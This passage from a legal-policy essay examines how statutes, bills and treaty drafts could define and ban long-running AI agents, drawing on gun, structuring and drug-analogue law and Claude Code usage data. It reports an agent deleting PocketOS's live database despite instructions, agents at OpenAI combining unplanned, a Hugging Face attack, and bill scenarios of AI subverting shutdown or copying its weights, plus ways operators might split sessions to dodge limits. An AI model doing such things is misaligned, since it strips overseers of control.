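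METR describes the individual agents' records as extremely long, so the incident provides little evidence about short sessions. A limit on each agent might have stopped many of them. But under a limit of 50 actions per agent, 700 agents could each stop after 49 and still take 34,300 actions between them.

The OpenAI case also shows that agents can combine without anyone deciding to combine them. OpenAI meant to keep these agents apart, so a law that covered only deliberate combinations would have missed them. The counting was difficult even with OpenAI's cooperation. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company, but they had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools they call "often-unreliable", and their data omitted a small fraction of the agents' communication.

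### The trigger and the timer

American gun law has faced a similar problem with hardware. Under the National Firearms Act of 1934, a machine gun is a weapon that automatically fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock is an accessory that lets a semi-automatic rifle slide back and forth, so that the recoil repeatedly brings the trigger against the shooter's finger. A rifle with a bump stock can fire 400 to 800 rounds a minute, compared with about 60 for an ordinary shooter without one. In 2017 a gunman using bump stocks killed 58 people in Las Vegas. ATF, the federal firearms regulator, then reclassified the devices as machine guns.

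In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that ATF had no authority to classify bump stocks as machine guns. The majority reasoned that the trigger resets before every shot, so each shot is a separate function of the trigger. The shooter also has to keep pushing the rifle forward with the other hand, so the rifle fires by "a single function of the trigger and then some". ATF objected that this reading made the law easy to evade. The majority replied that a law can be narrower than its purpose and still be useful, and that Congress could have based the definition on the rate of fire. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result, although he thought the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. He said Congress could amend the law. Members had proposed bills to ban bump stocks since 2017, but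 none had passed.

A matching clause for agents might read: "No person may run an AI system that carries out more than 50 actions automatically after a single start." A timer starts the scheduled assistant every ten minutes, so a court that reasoned like the majority would probably find 144 lawful starts a day. The drafter could replace "a single start" with "a single act by a person", which would cover the assistant because the firm switched the scheduler on only once. But the firm could then pay someone to press a key every 49 actions without reading anything, and argue that the key presses were equivalent to the shooter's use of his other hand.

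The clause gives operators very clear notice because they can count actions, and prosecutors wouldn't have to prove purpose. But it is over-inclusive, since it would still prohibit the program that checks 10,000 invoices. A literal definition is also slow to fix, and a regulator that tries to fix it alone may be unfair to people who relied on its earlier advice. ATF, for example, decided more than ten times that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns, then reversed itself and gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender the devices.

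### Kits that become agents

Nine months later, ATF won a case about guns sold in pieces. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires dealers to run background checks and makers to add serial numbers. It covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. Some companies sold kits of gun parts and claimed the Act didn't cover them. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen such a kit built a pistol from one in 21 minutes, using common tools and public instructions.

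In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld ATF's rule on gun kits by seven votes to two. The Court noted that people call a flat-packed table a table before they assemble it, because its function is obvious. The function of the kit it considered was also obvious from its name, "Buy Build Shoot". The Gun Control Act also expressly covers starter guns, which a novice can convert to fire bullets in less than an hour, so a kit that takes no longer must be readily convertible too.

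The Court rejected only the challengers' claim that the Act could never cover a kit. It compared the harder cases to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap, and did not decide how incomplete a kit has to be before it falls outside the Act. Under ATF's rule, the agency considers how much time, expertise and equipment a kit takes to finish, how easy it is to finish, and whether any missing parts are available.

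For agents, the clause might read, "A prohibited agent includes any combination of software, supplied together, that a person without specialist training can readily convert into one." It specifies "combination" because Congress had referred to combinations of parts in its definitions of silencers and destructive devices but not in its definition of a weapon, and the Court considered that omission perhaps the challengers' best argument.

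A vendor that sold the scheduled assistant as a package would fall under this clause, because a customer can remove the approver by editing a configuration file. But the clause would also cover far too much. Someone has to drill and file a pistol frame, whereas a capable language model can write much of its own scaffold when a customer asks. If 21 minutes of work by a novice is the standard, nearly every capable model that can use tools is a kit. A drafter could limit the clause to packages that contain all the necessary parts and that the seller evidently designed to run unsupervised. Schedulers sold alone would then be lawful, just as ATF accepts that it can't use this part of the Act to regulate triggers and barrels sold alone. The vendor's obvious response would be to leave out the scheduler and recommend a free one.

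Fair notice is the other weakness. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, thought that a business acting in good faith might have substantial difficulty telling which kits the Act covers. He was somewhat reassured because the Act requires wilfulness for most of these offences, so prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. Justice Sonia Sotomayor was less worried because a manufacturer can ask ATF to classify a product in advance, and not asking might suggest wilfulness. An AI regulator could, and probably should, offer the same service. But unlike a pistol frame, whose design may stay the same for years, software may be released in a new version every week, and a small change to the settings could make the last classification worthless.

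### Split deposits and split sessions

Banking law deals with the problem most directly. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and customers who want to avoid a report can split a large sum into smaller ones. Congress made this a crime in 1986. The U.S. Code section *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids anyone to structure a transaction with one or more banks "for the purpose of evading" the report, or to help someone do so. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

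The version for agents might read, "No person may, for the purpose of evading the limit on actions, divide an AI system's work among sessions, accounts or suppliers, or assist in doing so." This would cover the firm with 100 accounts and the customer with three suppliers, and the legislature wouldn't have to choose one unit of counting for every case.

The drawback is that prosecutors must prove a purpose. The scheduled assistant's firm may have chosen short sessions because they are cheaper, or because the model works better from brief notes than from a month of accumulated text. If so, the clause wouldn't apply, and the assistant could continue as before. Sessions that always stopped at 49 actions and restarted a second later would be much better evidence, like a series of deposits of $9,900.

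*Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) illustrates the difficulty of proving a state of mind. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. When he learned that the casino would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. He admitted that he had meant to avoid the reports, but the Supreme Court held 5–4 that prosecutors also had to prove he knew that splitting the money was illegal.

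Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg explained in the majority opinion that people may structure payments for fairly innocent reasons. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and others might fear that a bank's report would attract burglars. According to the Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction*, Congress removed the wilfulness requirement from the offence in direct response to the judgment.

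A clause for agents would need more protection for harmless conduct than Congress left in the banking law. A developer who ends every session at 49 actions so that someone can review the work has divided it because of the limit, but the limit is meant to encourage such reviews. The clause should therefore exempt any division that leads to a real review, so that a prosecutor can't treat careful compliance as evasion.

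Treasury regulations contain another useful rule, which doesn't depend on the customer's purpose. If a bank knows that several cash transactions on one day are by or for the same person, it must add them up and report the total if it exceeds $10,000. Companies that supply models or run agents for customers could have a similar duty to count sessions together if they know that the sessions serve one operator and continue the same work. The assistant's total would then reach 4,320 whatever the firm's motives.

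This duty and the ban on evasion would work better together than alone, because the duty would cover ordinary deployments and the ban would cover operators who hide the connection between their accounts. Neither would do much about agents that combine without human direction, as at Hugging Face, because no person intends to evade the law and the company may not learn of the connection until later.

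### Near copies of a banned agent

A legislature might instead worry that developers will change a banned agent slightly and release it again. Congress faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when chemists altered illegal drugs just enough to produce substances that were on no list. It passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986, which treats an analogue like an illegal drug if the seller intends it for human consumption. To count as an analogue, a substance must have a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug on one of the two strictest lists. Most courts also require a similar or greater effect on the nervous system, or proof that the defendant intended or claimed such an effect.

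The equivalent rule for agents would prohibit a system if it is substantially similar to a prohibited agent in design and in its ability to pursue a goal over a long period, and the operator intends it to run without human direction. The regulator would need to have already identified at least one prohibited agent for comparison. The rule would be useful against someone who rewrote that agent's scaffold in another programming language or moved its memory to a different supplier.

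But similar design does not reliably indicate similar risk. Two agents that share no code can behave almost identically, and a supervised assistant can have a design very similar to a banned agent's. Enforcement would therefore depend mostly on the second half of the clause, which tests ability and intent. The ability test would bring back the problems of measuring a time horizon, and under the intent test, the operator of the scheduled assistant could point to the person who approves code changes in its defense.

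Of the clauses borrowed from American law, this one gives the least warning of what it prohibits. Chemists can at least compare diagrams of two molecules, yet they still disagree about whether the two are similar. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado found the definition of an analogue too vague to apply to one drug after experts had disagreed about its similarity to a banned one. Other courts have generally upheld the law. The Supreme Court made convictions somewhat harder in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), which requires proof that the defendant knew either that the law controlled the substance or which features made it an analogue. If that rule applied to agents, an operator who knew that a system was similar to a banned one in design and equally capable could be guilty without having heard of the statute.

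### A ban that depends on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The treaty's lists determine which chemicals states must declare and open to inspection, not which chemicals can count as weapons. Chlorine is on none of the lists, and a water company may keep tonnes of it, but it is a chemical weapon if an army puts it in a shell.

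The Convention's definition also covers the chemicals, the munitions and the specialised equipment "together or separately", so a state can't escape it by storing the shells in one place and the chemicals in another. A version for AI might read: "Planners, memory stores, schedulers and tool runners, together or separately, are prohibited agents unless a person intends them for a permitted purpose and their type and number fit that purpose."

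As a domestic criminal law this would be alarmingly broad, because the legality of every office computer would depend on the exemption. The United States copied the treaty's definition into its criminal law, and prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of her husband's lover. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court decided that Congress had not meant the statute to cover such a local crime, although its words seemed to. Judges would probably exclude office computers in the same way, but the statute would not give people fair notice of where judges would draw the line.

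The criterion also fits the danger poorly. With chemicals, the forbidden purpose is to use their toxicity to hurt people. With a long-running agent, the operator's purpose may be ordinary, such as increasing a firm's sales, and the fear is that the agent will pursue it in ways nobody intended. Proof of a good purpose would therefore exempt many of the systems that Cohen and colleagues want to prohibit. The requirement that quantities fit the purpose is more promising. A firm that said it only wanted help answering e-mail would struggle to justify giving its assistant a year of prepaid computing power and the passwords to its bank accounts.

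### Who would be liable?

An aggregation rule determines whether the assembled system is prohibited, but a prosecutor still has to decide whom to charge. For the scheduled assistant, the natural choice is the operator, the firm that chose the goal, set the timer, granted the permissions and could see how the parts fitted together. But another operator may be a small business that bought the assistant ready-made and never opened the configuration file, or a person in another country with no assets.

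The host, which rents out the computers, is in a position similar to a bank's. It can see that a program starts every ten minutes, but it may not know what the program is for or have the right to read the customer's files. The model's provider receives the notes with each request, so it may know more about the goal than the host does. It loses that advantage if it has released the model for anyone to download. A duty to add up sessions that a company knows are connected would apply to both firms without making them guess, but it would also give them a reason not to look. Congress or a court could address that by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

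The scaffold's author usually has the strongest defence. Someone who published a general tool for free may have no contact with its users and no way to withdraw it. Holding the author responsible for every later combination would be like charging the maker of a barrel with selling a gun. It would be fairer to hold the author liable only for supplying a complete kit designed to run unsupervised, or for helping a particular customer evade the limit. Liability for helping can reach far. In the banking cases, prosecutors charged Ratzlaf, his wife and the casino employee who accompanied him to the banks.

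Splitting the parts among companies makes knowledge harder to prove. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had filed no reports. A federal appeals court allowed the jury to add together what the bank's different employees knew. That reasoning applies within one company and wouldn't let a jury combine what a model provider in California knows with what a host in Ireland knows, so the operator might be the only one with a guilty mind. OpenAI's agents don't raise this problem, because OpenAI had both built the models and launched the experiments.

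Congress has not settled the matter for lawful agents either. In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which covers agents that shop and manage accounts for consumers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill would require the agents' providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission and would give them duties of care and loyalty to users. But it doesn't settle who bears the loss among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent does something its user never authorised. In the firm's example, a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and receives a far more expensive booking than expected.

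The firm advises companies to address liability in their supplier contracts. A contract can settle who pays for the hotel but normally not who is criminally liable, and it doesn't help when the parties have never dealt with each other. If an operator downloads a free model and a free scaffold and runs both at home, there is no host to count the sessions and no provider to notice the goal, so a prosecutor would have to find the operator.

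## How do current laws, bills and treaty drafts define an agent?

United States federal law has defined a software agent since 2000. The E-SIGN Act, which makes electronic contracts valid, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that independently starts or responds to a transaction "without review or action by an individual" at the time. This behavioural test is broad enough to cover the checkout page of almost any web shop. The breadth does little harm because the Act uses the definition mainly to stop people from escaping a contract on the ground that a program made it. A ban that used the same definition would prohibit those checkout pages. The legal consequences of meeting the definition vary just as much among the newer texts, from a voluntary recommendation to 20 years in prison.

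### Laws and guidance already in force

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines AI systems by their "varying levels of autonomy" and their ability to infer from inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's guidelines on this definition, published in February 2025, set the minimum level of autonomy very low. A system has enough if it can produce an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly, even if a person supplied the input. Both a chatbot that answers one question and an agent that works for a month meet this minimum. The guidelines do exclude some software, such as a chess program that searches for moves using hand-written rules, because of how it reaches its outputs, so the definition depends on how a system is built as well as how it behaves.

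Most of the Act's duties depend on what a system is for, and its prohibitions cover practices such as social scoring, whoever or whatever carries them out. Autonomy matters again for general-purpose models, because an annex lists a model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it has access to among the evidence the Commission may consider when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk. The developer of a model that can act alone may therefore have extra duties, such as testing and incident reporting, but no level of autonomy makes a model unlawful.

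California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and is more specific about conduct. It requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's or user's control, and a model committing a cyberattack or something like theft or murder with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The word "meaningful" could let a court disregard approval from someone who clicks without reading. But the law requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, so a dispute over that word would be about whether a developer met those duties and owes a fine, not about whether its product is allowed.

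Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a model governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It describes agents by behaviour, as systems that plan and act over several steps toward a goal a user has set. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and access, and requiring human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions. The scheduled assistant is clearly an agent under this description, and to follow the framework its firm would probably have to extend approval from code changes to some of the commands. The definition can be loose because the framework is voluntary, so a firm doesn't commit an offence by wrongly deciding that its software isn't an agent.

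### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

The strictest American bill of 2026 defines what it prohibits by capability. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar that predates the bill's introduction, the bill covers any AI that has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", mental abilities at least equal to a person's in a wide variety of tasks. It also covers any system capable enough to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity".

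The words "can easily be modified" cover assembly from permitted parts, much as "may readily be converted" does in American gun law. A developer couldn't escape the ban by selling a model without the scaffold that makes it superhuman. Gun law has the starter gun as a benchmark for how much work counts as easy, but the summary has no equivalent. The clause is much narrower than one on agent kits would be, because nearly every capable model is easy to turn into an agent, while this clause applies only if the modified system reaches the prohibited level of ability.

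That level seems to have changed between the summary and the bill. On the day the Senate bill was introduced, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" and did not mention matching it. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the test as surpassing human abilities across most fields. If the ban covered systems that match people, it could apply to one that is only about as good as an ordinary office worker at many tasks, and some people would argue that such systems are already on sale. A ban on systems that exceed people would require lawmakers or regulators to choose whom to compare them with (the average adult, or the best specialist in each field) and which fields to count. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented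 threat' and 'national emergency'* makes the related point that regulators would have to determine when improvement across enough capabilities becomes unacceptable.

The clause on disempowering humanity is closer to a ban on agents, because planning and executing something on that scale requires a long horizon. But it too depends on what a system can do. It could cover a very capable model that only answers single questions, yet it would not cover the scheduled assistant that works for months on a firm's code with a mediocre model. An inspector would also struggle to prove that a system has this ability, because a realistic test carries the same danger that Cohen and colleagues see in testing for escape.

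The bill also has a temporary part with a much clearer threshold. According to The Standard, the House version generally defines an advanced AI system as one whose training took at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new federal department would adjust each year. Until that department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system. Llama 3.1, at about 4 × 10^25 operations, would exceed the threshold. If "modify" covers only the trained network, the scheduled assistant's firm could keep editing its scaffold during the pause, but if it covers the whole deployed system, adding a notes file to a covered model might be a violation.

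Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that a company could lose its authorisation to operate. With penalties this severe, the vague capability test is a serious fault. A developer can count operations before training begins, but can't easily know whether a finished model exceeds people in "most" fields.

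Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced its House counterpart, H.R. 10538, a day later. Both went to committee and neither has become law. Sanders plans to revive the legislation when the new Congress meets in January.

### An agent defined by its user's permission

The June discussion draft of U.S. Senator Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) has the most detailed definition of an agent in these bills, one that covers only agents the bill would protect. It defines a "custodial user agent" as a "software-based agent" that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform and that does so in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A large platform is one with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month.

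This definition depends more on authority than on behaviour, construction or capability. It leaves "agent" undefined, and a simple script that renews a library book could qualify if the library's platform were big enough. An agent that nobody can switch off, or whose scope has no limit, isn't a custodial user agent. Excluding such agents works because the status carries a benefit. Platforms would have to give registered agents the same access as their users, which Davis Wright Tremaine calls a "right of delegation" in its account of the introduced bill. An operator who wants that access has a reason to meet the definition. Under a prohibition, the operator would instead try to avoid the definition by changing the design just enough that one of its adjectives no longer applied.

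The duties attached to the status are closer to those of a human agent. A custodial user agent must act with the care of an "ordinarily prudent person", stay within the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and keep real-time records of its actions. It can't pass its authority to another company's AI system without the user's express and specific permission, and the other system then takes on the same duties. A similar rule in a ban would help against agents assembled from several suppliers, because each transfer of authority would be recorded.

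Providers could register by vouching for themselves, and the Federal Trade Commission or an approved certifier would evaluate the registration within 180 days. A certifier couldn't get most of its revenue from a single agent provider or platform. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* says registration is meant to guard against malicious apps that pose as helpful ones. The harshest penalty specific to agents would be deregistration, which would end an agent's right of access but wouldn't make the agent illegal.

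Tech Policy Press analyzed the draft and found that the necessary privacy and security measures weren't yet in place, which was probably why Warner had released only a draft. He introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, about three weeks after publishing the draft, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. The bill wouldn't cover the scheduled assistant unless the assistant dealt with a large platform on a user's behalf.

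### A goal nobody intended

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) does not define an agent, although a supporter quoted by Lieu's office praises developers who can "monitor and shut down their agents". The bill uses a 2020 federal statute's definition of artificial intelligence, which describes systems that pursue "human-defined objectives". It then adds any software or hardware that "operates autonomously" by using such intelligence. That wording would cover the scaffold around a model as well as the model itself.

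Two financial tests limit the effect of this breadth by excluding most systems. The computing power used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices, and the company offering it must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The first test is odd because computing gets cheaper. If cloud prices halved, computing power that had cost $150 million would be valued at $75 million, and the system could fall outside the law without becoming any less capable.

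The bill's nearest thing to a definition of a dangerous agent is its "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The examples are fairly concrete:

- The system disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes context.
- It changes its operating rules or safety restrictions without permission.
- It subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
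- It gains unauthorised access to its own model weights, the numbers that make up the trained network.

Logs can show most of these events, but a goal is hard to prove. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database seems to have been trying to finish its task, by means nobody wanted. The developer's lawyer would say that its goal was the intended one, while the government's lawyer would point to the first example, since the agent had been told not to run destructive commands and the database was live. The bill would still apply only if the system met the financial tests.

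An incident of this kind wouldn't make the system a prohibited agent, but the company would have to report the incident within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, from slowing the system down to shutting it off, and a company that defied the order could pay up to $20 million a day. The department would also have to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year. A statute like this one would have made it easier for ATF, which lacked the authority to redefine a machine gun, to regulate bump stocks. But Congress would leave an agency to draw much of the line, and a company couldn't be sure that a product exempt this year would be exempt next year.

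The firm that runs the scheduled assistant would almost certainly have no duties, but the company supplying its model might. That company would need to be able to suspend an account or a pattern of use, and doing so would stop the assistant. If the firm had downloaded a free model, nobody could stop the assistant this way.

The bill also exempts events inside structured tests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack on Hugging Face began inside such a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so it is unclear whether the bill would cover a similar incident. Lieu introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July with a Republican, Nathaniel Moran. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists 12 cosponsors by 19 October, two of them Republicans. At the end of November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just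 elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and he wanted the bill passed before the year's session ended.

### Liability, standards and self-improvement

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October, covers hacking by AI agents. According to MeriTalk, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable for failing to build in reasonable safeguards after it knew, or had reason to know, what the agent could do.

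This liability law would need a line between agents and other software, although, as Dunlop and colleagues argue, such laws can often do without one. The existing hacking statute generally requires a person to have entered a computer on purpose, and the operator of an agent that breaks in without being told to may have had no such purpose. The operator could be liable anyway if the software is an "AI agent", but the old rule would still apply to ordinary scripts, so defendants would have a good reason to argue that they ran a script. MeriTalk's paraphrase also attributes the recklessness to the agent, and a court would have to decide whether software can be reckless or whether the word refers to the operator's choices.

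Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. It would instead direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for finding, verifying and controlling AI agents, including an inventory of those on an organisation's systems. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) says monitoring should detect agents "behaving outside their approved limits". In that sense, an agent is rogue if it exceeds limits its own organisation has set, so the same behaviour could be approved in one firm and rogue in another. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) explains that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though federal contractors would face pressure to meet them. NIST would have a year to write them, and that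 work might produce a practical definition of an agent sooner than a criminal statute would.

Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models based on their behaviour. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill as a ban on models that recursively improve themselves or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, lasting until federal safeguards exist and a new agency has approved the activity. The ban on changing shutdown controls is easier to apply than the ban on recursive self-improvement, because an inspector can compare the controls before and after. Coding agents already write much of the software that AI companies use to build new models, and a person usually approves it at some stage. Whether that counts as a model improving itself depends on how much approval is needed to make the improvement a human act.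 The scheduled assistant could raise a small version of the same question if its notes file included a direction to edit its own instructions.

At the end of September, Khanna was still planning to introduce this bill. It would also create criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards, which is easier to define as an offence than anything based on what the model does.

Democrats won majorities in both houses of the next Congress in the November elections. Bills that the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends in early January will lapse, and sponsors who reintroduce them can change the definitions. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight of advanced AI, and may add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Those requirements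 would give the term "recursive self-improvement" a legal use without making the activity a crime.

### Three proposals for international limits

Treaty drafters also need wording that two governments that distrust each other will apply in the same way. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, comes closest to distinguishing services from agents. It describes the dangerous kind of system as one that combines high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with only one or two of these could still be a useful tool. A self-driving car, for instance, has autonomy without generality. Bengio and colleagues describe three similar pillars of agency, but they include the actions open to a system instead of generality.

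His outright prohibition is based on computation rather than the three properties. It caps training at 10^27 operations and running a system at 10^20 operations per second. Below the caps, systems that are strong in more of the three properties would face stricter requirements and heavier liability. This split is sensible because governments would only have to verify the computation caps in each other's countries, and could leave judgments about autonomy to national regulators, who can ask questions and inspect code. But it also means that a long-running agent below the caps would be subject to licensing rather than prohibited.

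*A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit superintelligence for 20 years. It would also ban AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems capable of breaking out of their environment. The first ban is close to Khanna's proposal. The second depends on ability, so a system could be illegal without ever having tried to escape. ControlAI would also require developers to justify in advance the limits on what a system can do. This is the closest any of these drafts comes to Drexler's idea of a bounded service, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer. A translation program could easily meet this requirement, but a general language model might never meet it, even if its owner used it only for translation, because its abilities are so hard to list.

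In 2025, the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that Khanna consulted, published a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Its main limits are numerical and far lower than Aguirre's. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Training Llama 3.1 took about 40 times that maximum. The draft would also restrict some AI research, because better methods would let developers do more below the limit.

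Of the three, MIRI's draft would leave inspectors the least room for dispute, but it doesn't try to separate agents from services. Training a new translation model with 10^25 operations would violate its training limit, while turning a small permitted model into an agent would not. MIRI can accept this because it wants to stop general progress toward superintelligence and sees the model as what needs controlling. A government that only wanted to stop long-running agents would have to give up a lot, including services like the translation model, to get a rule this clear.

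### Which texts prohibit agents?

None of these laws, bills or drafts prohibits AI agents as such. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, *A Narrow Path* and MIRI's draft would prohibit powerful systems whether or not they are agents. Khanna's bill would prohibit certain things a system might do to itself. Aguirre includes autonomy in what he wants to prevent, but his firm limit is on computation. The others regulate how people build, sell or use agents. None of them has an equivalent of the long-term planning agent that Cohen and colleagues would ban.

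| Text | Defines by | Key words or test | Effect | Status, start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-SIGN Act (US) | Behaviour | "without review or action by an individual" | Keeps contracts valid | In force |
| EU AI Act | Behaviour and construction | "varying levels of autonomy" | Regulates systems, mostly by use | In force, with some duties still to apply |
| SB 53 (California) | Behaviour | "no meaningful human oversight" | Requires safety plans and reports | In force |
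| Singapore's agentic framework | Behaviour | Plans and acts over several steps | Recommends controls | Voluntary |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Capability, with a compute threshold for the pause | "can easily be modified to exhibit" (sponsors' summary) | Prohibits superintelligence | In committee |
| AI AGENT Act (US) | Authority from a user | "scope-limited, and revocable" (June draft) | Grants access and imposes duties | Referred to committee |
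| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Behaviour, plus cost and revenue | "operates autonomously" | Requires a means of shutdown | In committee |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | Conduct | Hacking damage or loss | Makes operators and developers liable | Announced in October |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (US) | Behaviour | "outside their approved limits" (sponsor's release) | Creates standards, mostly voluntary | Introduced in September |
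| Human Control Over AI Act (US) | Behaviour | Self-improvement, or changing its own controls | Prohibits these until an agency approves | Planned in September |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Capability and autonomy | Autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Caps computation and licenses below the cap | Proposal |
| *A Narrow Path* | Capability and behaviour | Superintelligence, escape, AI improving AI | Prohibits all three | Proposal |
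| MIRI's draft agreement | Training compute | More than 10^24 operations | Prohibits the training run | Proposal |

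## Where would today's coding and computer-use agents fall?

Companies already sell agents that a ban might cover. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the Assistant in Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, show how differently the candidate definitions would treat the same software. The Assistant clicks through websites for its user, and Amazon has sued Perplexity over the Assistant's use in Amazon's store.

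Industry definitions of "agent" are little help in classifying these tools because they differ. Lassiter and Bent point out that OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. If a person approves every command, Claude Code is still an agent under Anthropic's definition but arguably not under OpenAI's.

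### How the two products work

Claude Code works on a developer's request until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic calls this stretch of work a turn. By default, the developer has to approve each action but can switch to full automatic approval. Claude Code can also pass parts of a job to subagents that work at the same time.

Comet runs on the user's computer. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, when a shopper asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) says the Assistant cannot operate without both the user's direction and those instructions. The scaffold is therefore partly on the shopper's computer and partly on Perplexity's servers, and its permissions come from the shopper's Amazon account.

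### How much freedom users give Claude Code

In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the public interface through which other companies use its models. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turn in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes by January, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. This growth was smooth across new model releases, which suggests it came partly from users trusting the product with more, not only from better models. The figure then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The data cover interactive sessions, so they are weak evidence about agents that start on a timer, like the scheduled assistant.

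Users approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in.

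The reasons for interrupting make this less reassuring. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more often because their tasks are harder.

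Claude Code also stops by itself, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. In 35% of these stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, in 12% it asked for missing credentials or access, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. These stops are useful, but a law could hardly depend on them, because the agent decides when to make them. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also ran on one of Anthropic's models, and it didn't stop to ask.

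People seem to supervise difficult work less closely than easy work. On the public interface, a person had some involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic used Claude to judge whether a person was involved, and Claude sometimes detected one where there was none, so the real figures may be lower.

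### Porting Bun

Jarred Sumner's July 2026 account describes a much larger job: porting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. The port came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with about 50 workflows and one engineer supervising. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day. Working eight-hour days, the engineer would have had to read about 1.7 lines every second to get through them all, so the engineer can't have supervised by reading every line.

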